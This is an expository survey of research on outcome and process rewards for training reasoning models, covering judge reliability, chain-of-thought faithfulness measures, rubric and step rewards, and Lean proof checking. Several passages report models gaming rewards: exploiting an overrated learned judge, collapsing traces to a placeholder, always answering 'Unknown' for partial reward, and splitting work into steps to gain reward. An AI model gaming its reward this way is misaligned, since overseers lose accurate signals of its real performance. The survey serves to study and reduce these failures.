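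The researchers then gave seven of the judges a false "correct answer". When it matched the wrong conclusion of a flawed solution, the share of such solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted the conclusion of an error-free solution, the share they flagged was 58 points higher. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judges placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, although that step contained no error.

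*Right Is Not Enough* uses the F1 score to measure how well language models recognised the flawed solutions in its data. The score combines the share of flawed solutions that a judge catches with the share of solutions it calls flawed that really are. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, o1 scored 75% and QwQ-32B scored 53%. Most of the solutions were flawed, which inflates these scores. On the 146 problems with final answers, a judge that called every solution flawed would score 75%. QwQ-32B's score rose to 74% when it judged one step at a time with a list of error types to look for.

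The hacking rates that Ren and colleagues report could be too high for some models and too low for others. They conclude that the rates are lower bounds because their judge found only 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed, but their figures also imply that about a third of the solutions it flagged were not hacks. Misses and false alarms nearly balanced on the solutions that experts labelled, where the judge flagged 32.4% and the experts 35.2%.

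Learned models that score individual steps have a similar weakness. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of two such models with annotations of solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores followed the correctness of the final answer more closely than the validity of the steps, and lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions. Process reward from such a model can therefore have the same faults as outcome reward.

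Answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes similar faults in leading physics benchmarks and warns that optimising for scores on them can penalise correct reasoning. When the key is wrong, a sound trace almost never earns the reward, so a is close to zero. If some unsound traces reach the key's answer, b is larger than a, and training on answers favours unsound reasoning.

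### Soundness before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on the answers to mathematics problems. Earlier comparisons of base and trained models used Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Trained models do better with a single attempt, but base models often match or beat them when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only raises the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce.

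But a large K also gives a model many chances to be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. If D of G attempts at a problem meet both conditions, the estimate is

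$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that K attempts, drawn at random from the G, include none of the D good ones. In the running example, 41% of attempts reach the right answer, and 27% reach it through sound reasoning. With five attempts, Pass@K is 93% and CoT-Pass@K is 79%.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It read each trace three times, without the answer key. The researchers report results for traces that passed at least one reading, most readings or all three.

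On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, as in earlier work, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had less of an advantage on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did no better than the base model.

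The researchers also checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. In one solution, the base model treats a rhombus as a square and still gets the right answer. In another, it enters two wrong distances into a formula for the volume of a tetrahedron, never evaluates it, and states the right answer. These checks focused on flawed solutions by the base model, so they support the judge's rejections better than its approval of the trained model's traces.

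Having the judge read each trace three times helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. If it wrongly passed 20% of flawed traces and the readings were independent, only 0.8% would pass all three. But the same model is likely to overlook the same flaw each time, so the real figure could be much higher. The judge's instructions also count missing steps as errors, and some of the base model's solutions are very brief, so part of the gap may exist because the trained model writes out more of its steps.

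A gap at K = 1,024 does not settle whether training created new reasoning. Suppose the base model finds a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 1,024 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, yet training that only changes how often the model produces each of its existing solutions could make it common. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It concludes that outcome-reward training improves behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

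Wen and colleagues also tracked the soundness of reasoning during their own training run. CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME rose within the first 20 steps. On training problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning, as we would expect if models often first solve hard problems with flawed reasoning.

The share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose slowly in this run, which puts the result between the two simple formulas for the best policy. In the run by Ding and colleagues, that share hardly changed. The two studies used different models and judges, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from training.

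### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A sound trace may still play no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence directly. They cut off a trace after k of its T tokens and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability that it then gives the same answer as with the full trace, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

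$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is near zero when a model's answer is already fixed before it starts writing.

They also measured the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), meaning whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. They removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't.

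SR measures whether a trace is self-contained, not whether it is true. In the minibus problem, "3 × 14 = 42, then 42 − 5" is sufficient. "Multiply the seats by the minibuses, then subtract the empty ones" is not, because the reader needs the numbers in the question. The incorrect trace "3 × 14 = 32, then 32 − 5" would probably also count as sufficient, since a reader who followed it would answer 27 both times.

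The main experiments trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as small sudokus, matrix rotations and geometry problems, with a separate GRPO run for each kind and rewards based on answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's trace for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

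One explanation is that the model didn't need a trace for many of these puzzles. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models were on average about 5 points more accurate than the models that wrote traces. On the other tasks, they were 18 points less accurate.

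This fits the theory, because if a model is equally accurate with and without a useful trace, answer rewards don't favor useful traces. The two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues is different because a model that answers in one step can't be right at every chain length. The starting point also matters, since tasks with higher SR before training tended to have higher SR afterwards (rank correlation 0.62). The correlation for CIR was 0.40.

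These results can be consistent with the improvement that Wen and colleagues found, because a trace can become sounder without becoming more important to the answer. The tasks also differ. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Both groups therefore saw traces improve on difficult mathematics. The 45-point gain in accuracy also means that 50 points isn't a strict threshold. Model size may matter too, since most tasks ended with low scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while SR generally rose for one with 7 billion.

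Other evidence on whether answers depend on the written reasoning is less encouraging. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier findings that outcome-based training raises accuracy without making reasoning traces faithful, and that after training for reasoning, models' answers less often follow a corrupted step in the trace.

A trace can also be useful without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained some of their small models on traces after shuffling the tokens in the first 10% of the sentences. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they answered 60% of problems with 23 operations correctly, compared with 58% for models trained on clean traces. When 30% of the sentences were shuffled, accuracy on problems with 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. If only the answers were checked, the models trained with 10% shuffling would have scored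 as highly as the ones that wrote mostly valid traces.

### Two ways to make traces matter more

Yu and colleagues found that a little supervised training before reinforcement learning helped. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They trained the smaller model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, then trained it on answer rewards as before. The table gives approximate final scores.

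| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. Two or eight examples can't teach a model much about a puzzle, so they probably mainly changed the kind of trace it wrote at the start. Answer rewards could then strengthen traces that the model had rarely produced before.

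Adding either CIR or SR to the answer reward, without worked solutions, generally raised both measures, but final accuracy stayed about the same as with answer rewards alone. On puzzles that the model almost never solved at the start, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy.

A model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. SR still rose, which resolved most of this concern. But neither the answer reward nor the SR reward requires the steps to be true. In the minibus problem, a model that wrote "3 × 14 = 32, then 32 − 5" and answered 37 could earn both.

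## Experiments that reward the steps

A grader who checked the arithmetic would reject "3 × 14 = 32", however useful the trace was and whatever answer followed. Process reward can provide that check, but it costs labels, computing time or both, so it has to achieve something that an answer check can't. The theorems and measurements suggest four conditions under which it should help:

1. Many right answers have unsound traces. If almost none do, an answer check already rewards sound traces and little else.
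2. Right answers are rare because the reasoning is long. Most groups of attempts then score zero throughout, and GRPO learns nothing from them.
3. A judge can assess the steps separately, so that a trace made of good steps is also a good argument.
4. The judge's labels are accurate.

Common false positives and rare successes leave room for improvement. Whether step feedback can use that room depends on the judge.

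### The first comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared answer feedback with step feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that many later studies also use. Answer feedback matched step feedback on final-answer error and needed fewer labels. Their best-known result is a fall in trace error, the share of right answers with unsound traces, from 14.0% in the best earlier system to 3.4% in their own best system. The two systems differ in more than the kind of feedback, so the fall doesn't measure what step labels contribute.

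Trace error that low required either step feedback or a learned reward model that imitates it. A reward model trained only on final answers could imitate step feedback. It predicts, after every token of a solution, whether the final answer will be right. Suppose the model can distinguish sound reasoning from unsound but can't work out the answer itself. Its best prediction is then the success rate for each kind of trace, which in the running example is 0.9 for sound traces and 0.2 for unsound ones. It therefore gives a false positive a score of 0.2, even though the training data labelled that solution as correct. An answer check would give the false positive a 1, the same score as a sound trace with the right answer.

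This works only if sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones and the reward model can't identify that answer itself. A reward model that can identify the answer can give a high score to any trace that ends with it. The judges that Fan and colleagues trained, which learned to locate errors from verdicts alone, may work in a similar way.

### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark, to test whether feedback on steps or on final answers trains a better reward model. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The process reward model, trained on step feedback, estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. It picked a solution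 with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model, trained on final-answer feedback, did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. It got 72.9% right when choosing among 100 solutions to each question, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. All of these figures are based only on final answers, so a chosen solution with a false step still counted as a success if its answer was right.

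The process reward model learned mostly from wrong solutions that earlier versions of it had rated highly, while the outcome reward model learned from an ordinary sample about ten times as large. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The large process model supplied two kinds, one judging each step up to the first error and the other judging only whether the whole solution was free of errors. The third kind was the usual check of the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward models, followed by whole-solution labels and then answer checks.

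This design separates two benefits of step feedback. A whole-solution verdict can reject a false positive that an answer check accepts, so the difference between their results mostly reflects the harm done by false positives. Step verdicts add only the position of the first error, so their further gain comes from knowing where a solution went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues think MATH may exaggerate the problem of false positives, so they prefer the whole-solution verdict as the baseline for outcome feedback, though they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. That choice is reasonable if the aim is a judge that picks right answers. But to test whether answer checks can teach sound reasoning, the baseline has to be the answer check, because accepting false positives is its main weakness.

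They attribute the difference from the 2022 results to scale. In their data, a little step feedback does about as well as a lot of answer feedback, and step feedback does better when both are plentiful.

### Where false positives are common

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They sorted the flaws into six types, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero or inferring a general rule from a few cases. In a "Miracle Step", the model jumps to the right result after reasoning that doesn't lead there.

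To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its top 64 candidate answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. They conclude that the model probably remembers some answers from its earlier training. Such memory helps unsound traces reach the right answer, so rewarding final answers favors sound reasoning less strongly.

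As a remedy, they trained a model with rubric rewards. A grading model compares the whole trace with a rubric, a set of criteria for that problem, and penalises logical flaws. It can give the trace one score instead of one per step, but unlike an outcome reward, the score depends on the reasoning. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME with 1,024 attempts at each problem.

| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
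|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one right answer reached soundly | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Share of solved problems with no sound solution | 54% | 25% |

Miracle Steps became 71% less common. Here, rewarding the reasoning also improved final answers, perhaps because a model can't use remembered answers on problems it has never seen.

In chess, a program can check much of the reasoning without a learned judge. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first taught models to analyse positions in a fixed format, using 10,000 worked examples. The model discusses candidate moves and gives each one a chance of winning and a likely continuation. A program extracts these claims and compares them with the analysis of a chess engine. The researchers then trained the models with rewards for the chosen move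 alone, or for both the move and the claims. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Worked examples only | Then answer reward | Then answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in claimed chance of winning, in percentage points | 31.0 | 45.2 | 21.8 |
| Predicted moves that match the engine's continuation | 32.3% | 18.3% | 37.6% |
| Chose the move it had rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

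Answer rewards more than doubled how often the model chose the best move but made its written analysis worse. Estimating a 50% chance of winning for every move would never be off by more than 50 points, so an average error of 45 points is very poor. The model could evidently choose good moves without making true claims, and the answer reward did not reward true claims. Adding step rewards improved the analysis, and the chosen moves remained about as good.

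The step reward is a weighted average over the kinds of claim, with more weight on those where the model currently scores lower. If μ is the recent average score for one kind of claim, its weight is proportional to e^((1−μ)/T), where a lower T makes the weights more unequal. With T = 0.5 and two kinds of claim scoring 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker one gets 77% of the weight. A minimum weight ensures that the kinds of claim the model already handles well still count toward the reward.

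Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where answer rewards improved accuracy but made the intermediate arithmetic less reliable. The reasoning tests in both domains cover the kinds of claim that the step reward checks, so they don't show whether the rest of the trace improved.

Step scores can also help select training data. Ye, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond Correctness*, keep right answers whose steps score well on average and wrong answers whose steps score badly. This removes the right answers that look most like false positives. The answer check still determines which attempts training strengthens. Final accuracy was more than 4% higher than with methods that blend step and answer rewards.

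### Where right answers are rare

A model with 1.5 billion parameters initially got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems that *VeriGate* examined. After one pass through the data with GRPO, it still got none on 39.9%. On a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%. *VeriGate* uses a process reward model only on problems where the model gets no reward. If a group of sampled answers to a problem contains both right and wrong ones, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct.

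With step feedback, the smaller model's final-answer accuracy averaged 27.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0%. The paper reports these gains as about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative improvements. A modified GRPO without step feedback reached 26.6% with the smaller model, so better use of answer rewards could produce much of the same gain. As with the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, the improvement is much smaller than the exponential one in the theorem about a tree with one correct path.

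Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. In one of their tasks, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of 5 to 14 links, each comparing two prices. In half the problems a necessary link is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown". After training with GRPO on final answers, all three models they tested answered "Unknown" every time, which earns half the available reward without any reasoning.

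The researchers tried many designs for step feedback, but none worked, either on this task or on a second one in propositional logic. The first task looks well suited to step feedback, because success is rare and a program can supply the price of every dish along the way. The researchers divided traces by sentence, by line or by explicit step markers. They took scores from a language model, from a program that matched intermediate values, and from the uncertainty of the model's own predictions. They rewarded the reasoning separately from the answer and also blended the two rewards. They published no scores for these attempts, so we can't tell how each one failed, but they note that a plausible reward for one task didn't carry over to the other.

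Adding a correct trace to every group of five attempts worked better. If all five attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The correct trace then gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45, whereas the model would have learned nothing from those failures under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on the price task rose from 50% to 66%, 61% and 99% for the three models. Training on easier problems first gave 94%, 50% and 97%, a large improvement for two models, while the smallest stayed at 50%.

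Both remedies give the model successful reasoning to learn from. A step judge can only evaluate the steps the model writes, so it has little to reward if the model almost never takes the right one. This difficulty doesn't arise in the theorem about the tree, because each step there has only two options and even a random policy often takes the right one.

### Good steps and a bad argument

A model can write steps that are each correct but don't form an argument. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using different mixtures of step and answer rewards. The step reward was the share of written steps whose results matched the calculations in a reference solution. They tested final answers on 1,319 problems and examined traces on 45.

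| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Right answers | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 18 |

Step reward alone gave the most correct answers and the fewest valid traces. The paper's results show that these traces were worse than those from answer reward, although its abstract describes them as better. Their length also differed more from that of the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps compared with 3.6 for answer reward. A language model that classified the errors often found contradictions in these long traces.

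The step reward formula makes this possible. A trace with nine matching steps and one fatal error scores 0.9, and two matching steps can contradict each other if one of them applies to a different quantity. A sound solution can also score lower because it uses a different method from the reference solution. If the reference solution to the minibus problem works out 3 × 14 in one line, a solution that adds 14 + 14 = 28 and then 28 + 14 = 42 has an intermediate result, 28, that doesn't match.

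Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once. The ten-point difference in accuracy is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but another training run might give a different result. With only 45 traces per model, the difference between 10 and 18 valid traces could be due to chance. The study is reasonable evidence that step rewards can help a small model find right answers, but it also gives reason not to treat more right answers as proof of better reasoning.

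### How a learned judge creates a gap of its own

A learned judge can accept incorrect steps, just as an answer check can accept unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. Lightman and colleagues print a solution to a problem about two people who exchange coloured balls. The solution counts 5 ways to restore the original bags when there are 10, and the process reward model accepts the step. Human labels aren't perfect either. To join that project, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of screening questions.

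Training can widen the gap between a judge's scores and the actual quality of the steps, because a policy rewarded for a kind of step the judge overrates will produce more of it. *VeriGate* shows this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy whose only reward was the product of the step scores from a judge, in this case a process reward model. The policy answered 31.2% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 71.1% for a policy trained on answers. Using the judge only when every attempt had failed restored accuracy to 71.0%. At 7 billion parameters, the difference nearly disappeared even without this restriction, with the two policies scoring 92.0% and 92.3%.

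A second judge can help detect the problem. The policy trained only on the first judge's scores averaged 0.51 from that judge and 0.03 from an independent one. The policy trained with *VeriGate* averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies answered correctly in less than 2% of cases in this test, so the first policy's higher score did not come from better answers.

The formula for the fixed share of sound traces helps estimate how accurate a judge must be. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound traces and 5% of unsound ones, and its mistakes are the same every time and unrelated to whether the final answer is right. If training can adjust each attempt separately and the KL penalty is nearly zero, the best policy produces only accepted traces, in the same proportions as the base model. The table shows what share of them are sound, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 as before.

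| What the reward requires | Base model sound 30% of the time | Base model sound 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66% | 4% |
| Judge's approval | 89% | 16% |
| Both | 97% | 46% |

The judge helps in both columns, but most of the traces it accepts on the hard problem are unsound. This is because unsound traces outnumber sound ones there by 99 to 1, even though the judge still rejects 95% of them. A judge that works well on ordinary problems can therefore be unreliable on difficult ones, where step feedback is most needed.

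Real judges may do worse than the bottom row suggests. If a judge's scores mostly follow the final answer, as Wang and colleagues found for two process reward models, it will tend to accept false positives, so adding it to an answer check will help less.

*VeriGate* tries to limit the effect of bias in the judge's scores by using only relative scores. For each step, it sums the judge's scores from that step to the end of the attempt, then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation of the sums to get the step's advantage. A bias that adds the same amount to every sum, or multiplies every sum by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages.

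That protection fails if the judge overrates every *step* by the same amount. An extra 0.1 per step adds 2 points to the sum at the start of a 20-step attempt but only 0.5 at the start of a 5-step attempt. The longer attempt would still gain from the bias, much as models in *Save the Good Prefix* earned more reward by splitting their work into many short steps.

### A reward for faithfulness

Rewards for faithful reasoning have a similar problem, because they also depend on an imperfect measure. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide, at a given moment, whether to speak or stay silent. The model reasons before it decides. A right decision earned 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus was meant to encourage faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that the decision depends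 on, whether or not it is sound.

The bonus didn't increase the dependence it targeted, and results on the other tests of faithfulness changed little compared with the untrained model or with training on right decisions alone. The quality of the decisions also stayed about the same. On a measure that combines performance on both choices, the model scored 0.549 after training with the bonus, 0.520 after training without it and 0.536 before training. Repeated runs with the same reward differed by more than these scores do. By contrast, the rewards that Yu and colleagues added generally raised the measures they targeted.

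Mendi and Bent trace part of the problem to how they measured dependence. Cutting the reasoning short removes its content but also disturbs the format the model needs to decide sensibly. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions than cutting it out. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on having some text there, regardless of its content.

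Because of this flaw, a rise in the measured dependence wouldn't have proved that the reasoning was faithful, but the flaw doesn't explain why there was no rise. They also note that GRPO can't learn from a group in which all eight attempts make the same wrong decision, which may partly explain it. But giving the model more varied attempts and longer training didn't improve its decisions.

### Small errors over long traces

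Even small errors in a judge can cause trouble when a model relies on it at every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for models that use a judge while writing. Its results concern sampling from a fixed model rather than step-by-step training, but in both settings the judge estimates how promising a partial trace is.

Suppose the final check is an answer check, and let V be the probability that the base model π₀ will reach a right answer from a given partial trace. A sampler can choose each next step with probability

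$$\pi(y_h\mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1})\;\propto\;\pi_0(y_h\mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1})\;V(y_1,\dots,y_h)$$

If V is exact, this produces the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being right. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace, as long as no single step is much more likely under the filtered model than under the base model. Writing complete attempts until one succeeds can take exponentially many tries, so an accurate step judge can give an exponential advantage.

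Two examples show how this can fail if V is only approximate. In the first, each step is the letter A, B or C, and an output is acceptable if it contains no C. With a perfect judge, the sampler would pick A and B equally often. Now suppose the judge overrates every partial output that ends in A by 10%. The sampler then picks A 52.4% of the time. Every output is still acceptable, but the distribution of outputs moves further from the correct one as the sequence gets longer. The total variation distance between the two is about 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.98 after 10,000.

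The second example uses a judge whose scores lag one step behind. Each step is 0 or 1, the base model produces each with equal probability, and the reward grows with the number of 1s. With an exact judge, the sampler would choose 1 about 73% of the time. The late judge gives both options the same score when the sampler chooses between them, so the sampler chooses 1 only half the time, like the base model. Yet the judge's estimates are never off by more than a factor of two. A similar delay occurred in practice when the process reward model in *Save the Good Prefix* sometimes placed the first error too late.

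Rohatgi and colleagues keep errors from building up by letting the sampler erase its last step. From any partial trace, the chance of erasing the last step is proportional to the judge's estimate for that trace, and the chance of adding a given step is proportional to the product in the formula above. A judge that detects errors late is useful here, because the sampler can still go back and undo a bad step.

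If the final check is exact, the finished traces follow the right distribution even when the judge's estimates are always off by a bounded factor. The sampler can leave a finished trace only by erasing its last step, and the weight of that move depends on the base model's probability and the final check. Errors in the judge's earlier estimates affect only how long the sampler spends on unfinished traces. In the basic version, the number of moves needed to get a finished trace grows roughly with the cube of its length, and a refinement reduces this to the square. Without an exact final check, the sampler isn't guaranteed to reach the right distribution, but errors still don't build up in the same way.

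The judge in this theory estimates the chance of passing the final check, not whether the steps are sound. If that check covers only the answer, even a perfect judge won't remove the filtered model's false positives, which reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Removing them requires a final check that also covers the reasoning, as it does when the answer is a formal proof.

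## Tasks where the reasoning is itself the answer

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every inference. In Lean, one such language, the author states a theorem, which becomes a goal, and then writes a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic either proves the current goal or reduces it to simpler ones. Lean works out the details, and its kernel checks the complete proof. A training method can then give a single reward at the end, 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

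Here is the arithmetic of the minibus problem in Lean, where `decide` proves a claim by computing it:

```lean
example : 3 * 14 - 5 = 37 := by
  calc 3 * 14 - 5
    _ = 42 - 5 := by decide
    _ = 37 := by decide
```

If a model writes 32 in place of 42, Lean rejects both lines, because 32 − 5 equals neither 3 × 14 − 5 nor 37. A check of only the final answer would miss both errors, because they cancel and leave 37. A model could also prove the whole equation with one `decide`, but Lean would then do the calculation, so the proof wouldn't be a lucky guess.

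The contrast is greater when a statement covers infinitely many cases. One exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, is to prove that |1 + z|² + |1 − z|² = 4 for every complex number z with absolute value 1. A Lean proof has to cover every such z, but if the exercise asked only for the value, a model could try z = 1, get 4 + 0 and answer 4 without knowing whether other values give the same result.

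When the trace is a formal proof, no unsound trace earns the reward, so b is zero and every accepted trace is sound. In the earlier example where only 1% of the base model's traces were sound, 4% of accepted traces were sound with an answer check and 16% with a judge that is right 95% of the time.

### Rewarding individual tactics

A sound optimum can still be hard to find. In the tree with one correct path, where b was also zero, a learner given feedback on final answers needed about a million attempts. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, tested whether feedback on each tactic helps. They needed no learned judge because Lean already reports where a proof fails.

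If Lean accepts a proof, every tactic in it gets a reward of 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the first wrong tactic and all later tactics get −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average proof reward from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually the tactic's name, so it largely determines what the model tries next.

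The training used groups of four attempts. If one of the four succeeds, the average proof reward is 0.25 and the advantages are:

| Tactic | From the whole proof | From the tactic | Total at its first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

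Training still discourages a valid tactic in a failed proof, only slightly less than an invalid one. The tactic rewards matter most when all four attempts fail, because ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group. With tactic rewards, the valid tactics get −0.05 and the others −0.1.

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, on 10,000 examples. They tested it on ProofNet and on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The scores are the percentage of theorems proved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts, with standard deviations.

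| Benchmark and attempts | Before this training | Whole-proof reward | Whole-proof and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, 32 | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 |
| MiniF2F, 64 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| ProofNet, 32 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| ProofNet, 64 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |

The evidence that tactic rewards help is modest. They added 1.2 to 1.4 points in three of the four comparisons and nothing in the other. With a second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, they added 0.4 to 1.0 points. These gains are not much larger than the standard deviations. Because the scores all come from final checkpoints, those deviations probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model. Results from a second training run might differ by more.

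Lean checked every proof behind these scores, so the proofs in the last column are no more valid than the others. The model just proves more theorems after the same amount of training. With whole-proof reward alone, it improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower level. Tactic rewards, when they have an effect here, change how quickly and how far the model learns. Tactic rewards alone did worse than whole-proof reward with 64 attempts, scoring 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet.

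Lean can check whether a tactic is valid but not whether it is useful. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model had to prove that any function f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b is either zero everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and then called a tactic that handles only linear arithmetic, where Lean reported an error. The substitutions received the milder penalty because they were valid, although they had brought the proof no closer to completion. Estimating the advantage by finishing the proof many times from each point could detect this lack of progress, but it would require many more attempts.

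A valid proof can also go unrewarded, because training stops the check after 15 seconds. This makes *a* less than 1, so training favours proofs that Lean can check quickly. When Kim and Yun compared time limits, 5 seconds gave the worst results, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30.

### Training a grader for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade such proofs, then used its grades as the reward for training another model to write proofs. The grader, or verifier, isn't given a reference solution.

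A model wrote proofs for 17,503 problems collected from online contest archives, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

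This is outcome reward again, with the score as the final answer. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could earn full reward by writing 0.5, even if the errors it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to score the verifier's written analyses as well, and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores by checking whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the proof's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate proof score with an invented justification could earn nothing.

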